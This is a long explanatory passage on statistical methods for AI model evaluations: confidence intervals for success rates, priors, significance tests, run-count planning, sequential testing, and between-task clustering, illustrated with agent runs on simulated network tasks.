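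The two papers disagree less than the title *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* suggests. Both recommend error bars on evaluation scores and a correction when questions come in related groups. Miller states that his method applies when the number of questions is large, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for benchmarks with thousands of examples. They differ over benchmarks with tens or hundreds of questions, such as HumanEval, a 164-question programming benchmark that Miller uses as an example. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a safe minimum, because it depends on the case, and argue that the alternatives are as easy to compute and no worse in large samples. This argument is strong for simple counts of successes. Ten runs of one task do not meet even Miller's condition, so his paper does not support using a Wald interval for The Last Ones.

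*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) provides a third comparison and introduces evalstats, a free program that picks a statistical method to suit the data. Arawjo tested the methods at twelve true success rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 simulated datasets for each combination of rate and sample size. Many of these rates are near 0% or 100%, which makes the test harder than one with evenly spread rates. The Jeffreys interval in the table is a Bayesian interval with the prior Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100% than the uniform prior does.

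| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage in any combination | Average width in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 |

The Wald interval's coverage rose from 69% with 15 results to 91% with 100. The t-distribution and the basic bootstrap did little better, with average coverage of 84% and 83%. Arawjo also drew small random subsets of real benchmark results and treated the score on the full benchmark as the true rate. The pattern was the same but milder, with coverage of 91% for Wald, 96% for Wilson and 97.5% for Clopper-Pearson.

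Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval. The Jeffreys interval did slightly better in the simulated data on a score that combines width and coverage, but Arawjo preferred to keep to non-Bayesian methods for consistency. The program reports no statistics for fewer than 15 results, so it would print nothing for The Last Ones. This minimum is reasonable for software that handles many kinds of score, but it is too strict for a count of successes, because the Clopper-Pearson interval is valid for any number of independent runs with a constant success rate. The interval is wide with ten runs, and leaving it out hides how uncertain the success rate is.

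### Is Clopper-Pearson too cautious?

Clopper-Pearson is the only one of these methods that guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate. To guarantee this, it has to cover more than 95% at most rates. The number of successes is a whole number, so the error probability moves in jumps and usually cannot equal 5% exactly. If a model with a true success rate of 90% is run ten times, the interval misses that rate only when the model succeeds six times or fewer. This happens in 1.3% of experiments, so the coverage is 98.7%.

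Bowyer and colleagues consider the Clopper-Pearson interval overly conservative and prefer the Wilson interval, as many statisticians do. In Arawjo's simulations, Clopper-Pearson intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson intervals. Because width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, an evaluator using Clopper-Pearson would need about 20% more runs to get an interval as narrow as Wilson's. The gap is larger in very small samples. For 3 or 6 successes in 10 runs, the Clopper-Pearson interval is 18% to 19% wider.

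The Wilson interval is narrow because its coverage can fall below 95% at some true rates. D'Oro and colleagues recommend it for agents with few runs per task and describe its coverage as near 95% even with three runs and success rates near 0% or 100%. That is true of its average coverage, but not of its coverage at every rate. With ten runs and a true rate of 98.3%, the Wilson interval contains the true rate only if all ten runs succeed, because its upper limit after nine successes is 98.2%. All ten succeed 84% of the time, so the coverage is 84%. The coverage of the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior similarly drops to about 79% just above a true rate of 97.7%.

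The choice depends on what the interval is for. Wilson intervals are the better choice for an evaluator who publishes intervals for dozens of models and tasks and can reasonably care about average coverage. Average coverage matters less for a claim that one particular model exceeds a safety threshold. The evaluator doesn't know whether that model's true success rate is one where the Wilson interval's coverage drops below the nominal level, and if it is, good coverage in other cases doesn't make up for it.

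The problem is worse for one-sided bounds. The one-sided 95% version of Wilson's formula replaces 1.96 with 1.645, and when all n runs succeed, the lower bound reduces to n/(n + 2.71). For 12 successes in 12 runs, that is 81.6%, compared with 77.9% from the exact calculation. An evaluator using Wilson's bound would therefore conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy is above 80%. But a model with a true rate of exactly 80% succeeds in all 12 runs 7% of the time, so the method makes this mistake more often than the intended 5%. For this reason, the exact bound is the right one for testing whether a success rate exceeds a threshold.

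### What a prior adds after a perfect record

Under a uniform prior, ten successes in ten runs give the posterior Beta(11, 1). The probability that the true rate lies below x is then x^11, so the one-sided 95% credible bound is 0.05^(1/11), or 76%. The corresponding confidence bound is 0.05^(1/10), or 74%. The credible bound has 11 in place of 10 because the uniform prior adds one imaginary success.

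More generally, the lower Clopper-Pearson limit equals the lower limit of a Bayesian analysis that removes the imaginary success from the uniform prior and keeps the imaginary failure. The upper limit equals the Bayesian upper limit when the imaginary failure is removed and the imaginary success is kept. Bowyer and colleagues therefore describe the Bayesian interval as a shrunken version of Clopper-Pearson.

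The posterior also gives the probability that the next run succeeds, which is the average of all possible true rates weighted by their plausibility. For a uniform prior this average is

(k + 1) / (n + 2),

known as Laplace's rule of succession. After 10 successes in 10 runs it gives 11/12, or 92%, and after the 3 in 10 on The Last Ones it gives 4/12, or 33%. Before any runs it gives 50%. The rule never predicts certain success, however long the record, but its result is a single best guess and says nothing about how uncertain that guess is. A model with a perfect record of ten and a model with 91 successes in 98 runs both get 92%.

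After only ten runs, other priors lead to very different conclusions. The next table shows four of them, each combined with the same ten successes in ten runs. Given the prior, the model's success rate exceeds the bound with 95% probability.

| Prior | Bound before any runs | Bound after 10 of 10 | Probability that the next run succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical: Beta(1, 9), average 10% | 0.6% | 37% | 55% |
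| Uniform: Beta(1, 1), average 50% | 5% | 76% | 92% |
| Optimistic: Beta(19, 1), average 95% | 85% | 90% | 97% |
| Even chance that the model never fails, otherwise uniform | 10% | 95% | 99% |

With the optimistic Beta(19, 1) prior, ten successes in ten runs put the model above 90%, while the confidence bound reaches 90% only after 29 successes without a failure. The prior supplies the other 19 as imaginary successes. Most of the evidence for the 90% claim therefore comes from the prior, which already put the model above 85% before the first run.

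The last prior affects the result even more. It assigns a 50% probability to the model being perfect, and ten successes raise this to 11/12, even though ten runs can hardly distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails once in 1,000. The posterior favours perfection because the prior puts half of the probability on that single value and spreads the other half thinly over all other rates.

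An optimistic prior is justified when it summarises real results from comparable runs and the evaluator fixes it before seeing the new results. For example, an evaluator could base a prior for GPT-6.2 Astra on its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in all 11 of its finished runs on Zero Energy. Adding those 11 successes in full to a uniform prior gives Beta(12, 1), and the newer model's own 12 successes then give a lower bound of 88%. Because the models differ, the evaluator might instead count each older run as half a run, which gives 85%. Ignoring the older runs gives 79%. Reporting all three bounds shows readers how much the conclusion depends on the older model.

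General confidence in a developer, or good results on easier tasks, is a much weaker basis for an informative prior. Bowyer and colleagues note that informative priors can tighten the intervals, but that the information needed to choose them well is usually unavailable or unreliable. A developer may sincerely expect its model to succeed 95% of the time, but a regulator who asks for a test wants evidence that doesn't depend on that expectation. For the regulator, the evaluator should use a uniform prior or an exact confidence bound and report any result from an optimistic prior separately.

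### Did the newer checkpoint improve?

The newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones twice as often as the older one. To see how easily chance alone could produce this gap, suppose both checkpoints have the same true success rate. Then every way of distributing the nine successes over the 20 runs is equally likely.

Fisher's exact test counts the C(20, 9) = 167,960 ways that nine successes can fall among 20 trials, ten per checkpoint. In C(10, 3) × C(10, 6) = 25,200 of these, or 15%, the older checkpoint gets exactly three successes and the newer one gets six. Including the cases where the older checkpoint gets fewer than three raises the share to 18.5%. The newer checkpoint could equally have come out behind by as much, so the two-sided test doubles this to a p-value of about 0.37. This means that two equally capable checkpoints with nine successes between them would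 differ by at least this much in about 37% of comparisons.

The result is far from showing that the newer checkpoint is better at this task by the usual standard of 0.05. The older checkpoint had three successes, so the newer one would have needed nine to meet that standard (p = 0.02). Eight would have given p = 0.07.

It would be just as wrong to conclude that the checkpoints are equally good. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, a comparison with ten runs each would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 12% of the time, so a larger p-value is weak evidence that the rates are equal. An interval for the difference shows the uncertainty more clearly. Robert Newcombe's 1998 method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, puts the newer checkpoint's true rate between 12 percentage points below the older one's and 60 points above it.

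Checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap is a poor substitute for a significance test. Two models with 2 and 8 successes in 10 runs each have overlapping Clopper-Pearson intervals, 3% to 56% and 44% to 97%, but Fisher's test gives p = 0.02. Miller's more sensitive method compares two models' scores question by question, but it doesn't help with The Last Ones because there is no natural way to pair one model's repeated runs of a single task with the other's.

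In a Bayesian comparison with independent uniform priors for the two rates, the probability that the newer checkpoint is better is 90%. Fisher's test is less favourable because, as Bowyer and colleagues explain, it corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with very conservative priors, which add an imaginary success to one model's results and an imaginary failure to the other's. If the older checkpoint gets the success, the probability that the newer one is better drops to about 82%. Neither figure should be taken too literally, because independent priors don't account for the fact that two versions of one model probably have similar abilities. A prior that did would give more weight to smaller differences.

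AISI also had results from another simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which the newer checkpoint completed in 3 of 10 attempts and the older one had never completed. If the older checkpoint also made ten attempts, Fisher's test gives p = 0.21, which is also weak evidence, but in the same direction. Counting completed steps would give more information about each run than recording only success or failure. The older checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, so even its failed runs often got far.

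OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the older checkpoint each finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Both have a Clopper-Pearson interval of 7% to 65%, so their true success rates could be far apart despite their equal scores. AISI would need close to 50 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between true rates of 30% and 60%.

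## How many runs does it take to place a model above 50% or 90%?

Twelve successes in 12 runs are enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy is above 50%, but not that it is above 90%. Claude Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 runs on The Last Ones don't show whether its rate is above or below 50%. An evaluator who wants a firmer answer should plan the number of runs before starting. The number depends on whether the aim is to estimate the rate to within some margin or to show that it exceeds a threshold.

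### Estimating a rate to within a margin

Suppose an evaluator wants a 95% interval that extends no more than a margin m on either side of the observed rate. In the normal approximation, the interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the evaluator sets 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ) equal to m and solves for n:

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / m².

| Margin | Runs at a true rate of 50% | Runs at a true rate of 90% |
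|---|---|---|
| ±10 percentage points | 97 | 35 |
| ±5 percentage points | 385 | 139 |

An evaluator with no idea of the true rate can plan for 50%, which is the worst case.

A margin of 10 points is not very informative for a success rate near 90%, although the table shows that it takes few runs to achieve. The success rate could be anywhere from 80% to 100%, so the failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 20%, which is double the estimate. For a model that has to work unsupervised, the failure rate is usually what matters. Narrowing it to between 7.5% and 12.5% takes 554 runs by the same formula.

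With 35 runs, the normal approximation is also poor near 90%. If the model succeeds in 32 of them, the Clopper-Pearson interval is 77% to 98%, so the failure rate could be anywhere from 2% to 23%. The approximation is good enough for planning, but the evaluator should report an exact or Wilson interval after the runs.

### Testing against a threshold

Often nobody needs the rate itself. A company that will only deploy an agent with a success rate above 90% needs a yes or no, and a test for that has four steps:

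1. Choose the threshold and the highest acceptable chance of passing a model that is not above it, usually 5%.
2. Choose a higher true rate at which a model ought to pass, and how often it ought to, for example 95% and four times out of five.
3. Use the binomial formula to find a number of runs n and a number of permitted failures c that meet both requirements.
4. Do the n runs and pass the model if it fails at most c times.

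The test can wrongly pass a model whose true success rate is at or below the threshold (a false pass) or wrongly fail a model whose rate is above it. The test's power is the probability that it passes a model above the threshold. Step 3 only has to check the false-pass rate for a model at the threshold, because a weaker model is even less likely to have so few failures. A model passes exactly when its one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson lower bound is at or above the threshold.

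A test's power depends on the model's true success rate, so a statement like "this test has 80% power" is incomplete without that rate. For example, a test that places a model above 90% if it succeeds in all 29 runs has only 23% power when the model's true rate is 95%.

The choice of which error to limit to 5% also matters. *Understanding Binomial Sequential Testing* (2005), from the US Defense Department's Reliability Analysis Center, describes a plan for testing a device that should work 90% of the time and is unacceptable at 80%. The tester tries 20 devices, accepts the batch if at least 16 work and rejects it if at most 13 do. If 14 or 15 work, the tester tries another 20 and accepts the batch if at least 33 of the 40 work. A batch at 90% passes 98% of the time, but by the same formula a batch at 80% passes 67% of the time. The plan is based on the presumption that the batch is good,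 which protects the manufacturer. A regulator who used it for AI models would approve about two-thirds of those with an unacceptable success rate of 80%.

### Plans that allow failures

Allowing a few failures raises the power, provided that the evaluator adds enough runs to keep the false-pass rate under 5%. For one permitted failure, a model at exactly 90% passes with probability

0.9^n + n × 0.1 × 0.9^(n − 1).

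A model with a true success rate of 90% has a 5.2% chance of failing at most once in 45 runs and a 4.8% chance in 46, so an evaluator who allows one failure needs 46 runs to keep this chance below 5%. The table gives the test plans with the fewest runs for a 90% threshold and the probability that models with different true success rates pass each one.

| Runs | Failures permitted | True rate 90% (false pass) | 95% | 98% | 99% |
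|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% | 56% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 32% | 77% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 41% | 88% | 98% |
| 76 | 3 | 4.7% | 47% | 93% | 99% |

Permitting one failure makes a model with a true success rate of 98% or 99% much more likely to pass. A model at 95% still passes less than half the time, even with 76 runs. Giving it an 80% chance of passing takes 179 runs with up to 11 failures permitted, which would cost about $30,000 at the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy.

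Run counts between those in the table waste money. For example, 40 runs are too few to allow a failure, so the model has to succeed in all 40, and a model with a 95% success rate does so only 13% of the time. The evaluator would pay for 11 more runs than the 29-run plan requires and get a less powerful test.

Engineers have used such plans for decades. The standards body ASTM describes them by the reliability to be shown, the confidence, the sample size and the number of permitted failures, and any three of these determine the fourth. Reliability and confidence are easy to mix up. In *Binomial Distribution*, a US Army report for statisticians, Collins (2010) gives the example of a client who wants "90% confidence on 95% reliability" and prescribes 29 runs with no failures or 46 with one, but those plans give 95% confidence in 90% reliability. A model with a true success rate of exactly 95%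 would pass the 29-run plan 23% of the time, so the client would have only 77% confidence in 95% reliability.

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) give the right counts for Collins's client in a table in *CORE-RL*. They test controllers for simulated robots without looking inside them, and certify a controller if the upper bound on its failure rate is at most 5%. At their confidence level of 90%, a controller whose true failure rate is exactly 5% passes up to 10% of the time. The last column below adds the counts for the more usual 95% confidence level.

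| Failures observed | Runs needed at 90% confidence (*CORE-RL*) | Runs needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 59 |
| 1 | 77 | 93 |
| 2 | 105 | 124 |
| 3 | 132 | 153 |

The *CORE-RL* table also lists 306 runs for 10 failures and 2,275 for 100. In the last case, the observed failure rate is 4.4%, so close to the 5% limit that it takes a very large sample to show that the true rate is also below 5%. GS and colleagues could do 10,000 runs per setting because their robots are simulated.

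### Runs needed when the true rate is close to the threshold

The next table gives the fewest runs needed to keep false passes at or below 5% while giving a model with the stated true success rate at least an 80% chance of passing. The last two rows use the normal approximation, and the others use the binomial formula.

| Threshold | True rate | Runs | Failures permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 8 | 1 |
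| 50% | 80% | 18 | 5 |
| 50% | 70% | 37 | 13 |
| 50% | 60% | 158 | 68 |
| 80% | 90% | 82 | 10 |
| 90% | 98% | 61 | 2 |
| 90% | 97% | 76 | 3 |
| 90% | 95% | 179 | 11 |
| 90% | 92% | about 1,300 | |
| 90% | 91% | about 5,400 | |

A dozen runs can place a very good model above 50%, but not a model whose true rate is only slightly above 50%. The number of runs needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between the true rate and the threshold, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of n. Halving the distance from 50%, from 20 points to 10, roughly quadruples the runs needed, from 37 to 158. Telling 90% from 80%, also 10 points apart, takes only 82 runs because results vary less at high rates.

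The evaluator doesn't know the true rate when planning the test, so step 2 means deciding which good models they are willing to see fail. Someone who plans for a true rate of 98% accepts that a model at 95% will probably not pass. A pilot of a few runs can help with this choice, but those runs should not count towards the final test unless the plan includes them from the start.

Comparing two models takes more runs than comparing one model with a fixed threshold, because both observed rates are uncertain. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, estimate that distinguishing a robot control program with a 60% success rate from one with a 70% success rate takes about 356 trials per program, or 712 in total. Showing that one program with a true rate of 70% is above a fixed threshold of 60% takes about 142 trials.

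### Pass, fail or inconclusive

Failing the 29-run test does not show that a model's success rate is below 90%. A model that succeeds 28 times has an observed rate of 97% and a Clopper-Pearson interval of 82% to 99.9%, so its true rate could be above or below 90%.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for checking whether an agent still works after its developers change something, gives one of three verdicts. The agent passes if the whole 95% interval is at or above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive. In the paper's example, the threshold is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. The lower limit of the Wilson interval is about 79% after 50 runs and about 83% after 100, so both verdicts are inconclusive. After 200 runs the lower limit is just above 85%, and the agent passes.

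The rule gives sensible answers when applied to the Clopper-Pearson intervals for AISI's results. GPT-6.2 Astra's interval on Zero Energy is 74% to 100%, so it passes at a threshold of 50% and is inconclusive at 90%. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones is 7% to 65%, so it fails at 90% and is inconclusive at 50%. A plain pass-or-fail rule would fail both models at 90%, although only Claude Mythos Preview has been shown to be below that level.

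Under this rule, a two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of a false pass, so a model with no failures needs 36 runs instead of 29 to clear 90% with the exact method. Evaluators who want the usual 5% chance of error for each verdict can use a 90% interval. A more serious problem arises when evaluators respond to an inconclusive verdict by adding runs and checking again, as the sequence of 50, 100 and 200 runs in Bhardwaj's example might suggest. The ordinary interval does not account for repeated checks.

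### Why running until the result looks good breaks the bound

An evaluator could use the four plans for a 90% threshold one after another. The model gets 29 runs and passes if none fails. Otherwise, the evaluator continues to 46 runs and allows at most one failure in total. If the model still hasn't passed, the evaluator continues to 61 runs with at most two failures, then to 76 with at most three. Each plan on its own has a false-pass rate below 5%.

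A model with a true rate of exactly 90% passes at the first check with probability 4.7%. It can also miss the first check and pass the second, by failing once in the first 29 runs and succeeding in the next 17. This adds

29 × 0.1 × 0.9^28 × 0.9^17 = 2.5%.

The third check adds 1.8% and the fourth 1.3%, for a total of 10.3%, about twice what the evaluator meant to allow. The binomial formula is still correct for each check, but the model has four chances to pass, and a pass at any check is final. If the evaluator checked after every run, with no limit on the number of runs, a model exactly at the threshold would be certain to pass eventually.

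Extending the earlier test from 12 successes to 29 was harmless because the model could pass only at the end. Here it can pass at any check, so the data determine when the test stops. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an ordinary confidence interval keeps its coverage only if the number of queries is chosen in advance. *AnyRank* (2026), which ranks programs that control robots, links this problem to p-hacking, in which researchers keep collecting or reanalysing data until a result counts as significant.

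GS and colleagues give the still common advice to save effort by adding runs only while certification remains feasible, but their table assumes a fixed number of runs. Adding runs and retesting after each near miss is therefore unsafe, although giving up early on a hopeless controller is safe because it can only reduce the number of passes.

An evaluator who plans only a few checks can keep the total false-pass rate at or below 5% by dividing that 5% among them. With four checks, each may have a false-pass rate of 1.25%, so passing at the first check requires 42 successes in a row instead of 29.

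### A test that can stop at any time

Abraham Wald developed a better solution in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. It uses the likelihood ratio from the discussion of perfect records and updates it after every run. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a model is above 50% and thinks a good model would succeed about 80% of the time. Each success is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as probable at 80% as at 50%, and each failure is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as probable. The evaluator starts with a ratio of 1 and multiplies it by 1.6 after each success and by 0.4 after each failure. The evaluator passes the model when the ratio reaches 20 and fails it when the ratio falls to 0.2.

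If the model succeeds four times, fails once and then keeps succeeding, the ratio develops like this:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | success | success | success | success | failure | success | success | success | success | success |
| Ratio | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 10.7 | 17.2 | 27.5 |

The model passes after ten runs. It would have passed after seven with no failures, and two failures at the start would have ended the test immediately.

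For a model with a true rate of 50%, the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, because the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1. A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20, whatever rule they use to decide when to stop. The false-pass rate is therefore at most 5%, no matter how often the evaluator checks the results. For weaker models, the game is worse than fair and the chance is smaller. By the same argument in reverse, a model with a true rate of 80% has at most a 20% chance of failing.

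For the first 29 runs, the sequential test is equivalent to a points rule that adds one point for a success, subtracts two for a failure, passes the model at 7 points and fails it at −4 or below. Exact calculation shows that under this points rule, a model at 50% passes 3.0% of the time and needs 8 runs on average, while a model at 80% passes 86% of the time and needs 13.5. The fixed plan, with 18 runs and five permitted failures, passes the same models 4.8% and 87% of the time. If the evaluator stops as soon as the outcome is certain, the fixed plan needs about 12 runs on average for the model at 50% and 16 for the model at 80%. The sequential test uses fewer runs on average but can run past 18, so the evaluator has to keep extra runs available.

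The savings grow with the length of the fixed plan. To tell 95% from 90% with the same limits of 20 and 0.2, the fixed plan needs 179 runs. By Wald's approximate formulas, the sequential test needs an average of about 126 runs for a model at 95% and 69 for one at 90%. Gao and colleagues report saving up to 32% of trials in robotics. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) also found that sequential tests of robot programs needed far fewer trials than the maximum when the programs were easy to tell apart. It extended the method to scores for partial progress.

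Bhardwaj uses Wald's test with the burden of proof reversed, so that α limits the chance of failing a good agent. His example tests whether an agent still succeeds 90% of the time or has dropped to 80%. He reports averages of 52 and 34 runs for the two cases, compared with 109 for a fixed test, but his own formulas give about 54 runs in both cases, compared with 190. Wald's test does save runs, but his formula for the fixed test is meant for comparing two versions. A fixed test of a single version would take only about 100 runs.

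Wald's test needs a specific alternative, and a poor choice is expensive. With an alternative of 95%, even a model that never fails needs 56 successes to clear a threshold of 90%, because each success hardly separates the two rates. An evaluator who doesn't want to name an alternative can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true rate at every point in the test. One way to build it is to average the likelihood ratio over every alternative from 0% to 100%. After n successes in n runs, the average ratio against a candidate rate p is

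1 / ( (n + 1) × p^n ),

and the evaluator excludes p once this has reached 20. After 12 successes in 12 runs the lower bound is 63%, compared with 78% for the fixed plan. Clearing 50% takes 8 straight successes instead of 5, and clearing 90% takes 69 instead of 29. This is the price of being allowed to stop whenever one likes, and an evaluator who knows in advance that there will be exactly 12 runs has no reason to pay it.

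Bayesians object that correcting for repeated checking is unnecessary. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) bases its method on the stopping rule principle, which states that a posterior depends only on the prior and the data, not on why the evaluator stopped. This is correct, and if the true rates of many models follow the prior, 95% credible bounds are right for 95% of them under any stopping rule. But repeated checking still raises the chance that a model exactly at the threshold will pass. A developer choosing among its own models may be content with the Bayesian guarantee, while a regulator who expects developers to keep testing until they pass should insist on a method that limits this chance.

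*Knowing When to Stop* also distinguishes rules that stop when the interval is narrow enough from those that stop when the evidence favours one answer. Stopping for precision suits someone who wants an estimate, and it makes a model less likely to pass on a lucky streak. Both kinds of rule assume that early results are no better or worse on average than later ones. Long agent runs can easily violate this assumption if an evaluator starts several at once and counts them as they finish. A successful run ends when the model reaches its goal, but a failing run often continues until it hits the time or token limit, so the first results are disproportionately successes. The evaluator should count runs in the order they started and wait for the slow ones before updating the ratio.

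## Do repeated runs of one task count as much as runs of different tasks?

The newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and another simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Together that makes 9 successes in 20 runs, or 45%. Whether an evaluator can put 20 runs into the interval formulas depends on which of three success rates they want to know:

- the rate on one task, such as The Last Ones,
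- the average rate over a fixed set of tasks, here the two networks,
- the average rate over the wider class of tasks that the set stands for, such as corporate networks of similar size.

Every run of a task adds information about the first two. The tenth run on The Last Ones adds much less information about the third than a first run on a new network would, because it mostly gives more detail about a network the model has already attempted nine times.

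### Three ways to spend 100 runs

An evaluator who can afford 100 runs might run one task 100 times, ten tasks 10 times each, or 100 tasks once each.

The first design suits a team that only cares about one task, because it gives a good estimate of that task's success rate but no information about how the rate varies from task to task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of coding agent and model 52 times each on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They scored the programs on a continuous scale instead of as successes or failures. The scores of a typical combination varied more from run to run than the six averages differed from each other. With three runs each, the weaker of two combinations came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that a reliable comparison would take about 39 to 113 runs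 of each combination, and the resulting ranking would only hold for this task.

Running 100 tasks once each is the best way to use 100 runs to estimate the success rate on a wider class of tasks, provided that the tasks are a random sample from that class. Each run is then an independent draw, and the ordinary binomial formulas apply. But one run per task can't show whether a model always solves half of the tasks or solves every task half of the time. Ten runs of each of ten tasks can show this, though the estimate for the wider class is less precise.

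### Variance between tasks and within tasks

Suppose an evaluator draws m tasks at random from the wider class and runs each r times. Luck enters twice, in the choice of tasks and in the outcomes of the runs. The between-task variance, σ_b², is the variance of the true success rates across the class. The within-task variance, σ_w², is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single run, over the tasks. The variance of the observed average is then

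σ_b² / m + σ_w² / (m × r).

Running more tasks reduces both terms, but running the same tasks more times reduces only the second. The first term disappears if the evaluator only wants the average over the fixed set, because a repeat of the experiment would use the same tasks.

For results graded as success or failure, σ_b² and σ_w² add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average success rate in the wider class. The next table gives the standard errors in percentage points for assumed values of μ = 50%, σ_b² = 0.15 and σ_w² = 0.10.

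| Design | Rate on a typical task in the set | Average over the fixed set | Average over the wider class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 100 runs | 3.2 | 3.2 | 39 |
| 10 tasks, 10 runs each | 10 | 3.2 | 13 |
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 32 | 3.2 | 5 |

All three designs use 100 runs, so they measure the success rate on their own tasks equally well. The error in estimating the success rate for the wider class of tasks is almost eight times as large with one task as with 100.

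In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the two variances from the results. Runs of a single task give no estimate of σ_b², so an evaluator who only has The Last Ones cannot calculate how far off their estimate might be for other networks. Having two tasks hardly helps. If the observed rates are 60% and 30%, their average has a standard error of 15 percentage points, but the t-distribution for two values requires a multiplier of 12.7 instead of 1.96. The interval would therefore extend 190 points either way, which is more than the whole scale.

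### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the between-task share of the total variance:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

ρ is also the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same task. If every task has the same success rate, ρ is 0. If the model always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at the rest, ρ is 1, and a second run of a task adds no information. In the table above, ρ is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6.

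Putting ρ into the variance formula gives

μ(1 − μ) / (m × r) × (1 + (r − 1)ρ).

The first factor is the binomial variance for m × r independent runs. The second factor, 1 + (r − 1)ρ, is the design effect, the factor by which clustering raises the variance. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, traces the design effect to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys, where researchers interview several people in the same neighbourhood.

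For ten tasks with ten runs each and ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4. For estimating the success rate on the wider class of tasks, the 100 runs are therefore equivalent to 100 / 6.4, or about 16, independent runs. Two runs of each task would be equivalent to 12.5, and adding more runs on the same ten tasks could never raise the total above 10 / 0.6, or about 17.

To estimate ρ from real results, an evaluator needs at least two runs per task. Suppose a model succeeds 10, 10, 9, 8, 6, 4, 2, 1, 0 and 0 times in ten runs of ten tasks. The calculation has three steps:

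1. For each task, compute p̂(1 − p̂) from the observed rate p̂. Average these values and multiply by r/(r − 1) to correct for using observed rates. This gives σ_w² = 0.109.
2. Compute the variance of the ten observed rates, dividing by nine. This gives 0.169, but part of it is luck within tasks. Subtracting σ_w²/r = 0.011 leaves σ_b² = 0.158.
3. Divide 0.158 by 0.158 + 0.109, which gives ρ = 0.59.

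Runs of a single task can be clustered too. If an evaluator starts 12 runs in three batches of four and a slow server can spoil a whole batch, runs in the same batch are correlated, just as runs of the same task are in a evaluation with several tasks. With a within-batch correlation ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1.6, and the 12 runs give about as much information as 7.5 independent runs. If all 12 succeed, the lower bound on the true success rate is then roughly 67% instead of 78%. Evaluators can't detect the correlation from these results, because ρ cannot be estimated when all results are the same. They have to rule it out by the way they set up the runs.

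### Why one pooled interval is wrong for both questions

The ten tasks in the example produced 50 successes in 100 runs. Pooling the runs into one count gives a 95% Wilson interval of 40% to 60%, which is too wide for the average success rate over these ten tasks and much too narrow for the average over the wider class of tasks.

For the fixed set, only the within-task variance matters. The standard error is √(0.109 / 100) = 3.3 percentage points, and the interval is about 44% to 56%. For the wider class, Anglin recommends a Wilson interval that uses the effective number of runs instead of the actual number and reduces it further when there are few clusters. Here this gives 25% to 75%. Anglin studies text classifiers tested on several texts by each author, but the calculation is the same with tasks in place of authors. In her simulations with 20 authors and about 30 texts each, an interval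 closely related to the Wilson interval had 93.0% coverage with the effective-number correction alone and 94.7% when the correction for few clusters was added.

Differences between tasks make the fixed-set average more certain. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives the extreme case, in which a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. Its score on the set is then exactly 50% every time, with no sampling error. A pooled interval is too wide here because it includes the variance of a coin flip for every run, which counts the fixed differences between problems as chance. For new problems, those differences do add chance variation, since the next sample may contain more hard ones. The pooled interval is then too narrow, because it counts five runs of one hard problem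 as five separate hard problems.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, which Ye cites. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles, and repeated everything with a second prompt. After setting aside two models with inconsistent settings, they found a median ρ of 0.74. The pooled interval was typically about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and twice as wide as necessary for the fixed set. For example, GPT-4.1 solved 59.6% of the problems on average. Its pooled interval was 8.6 percentage points wide, compared with 18.2 for new problems and 4.1 for the fixed set.

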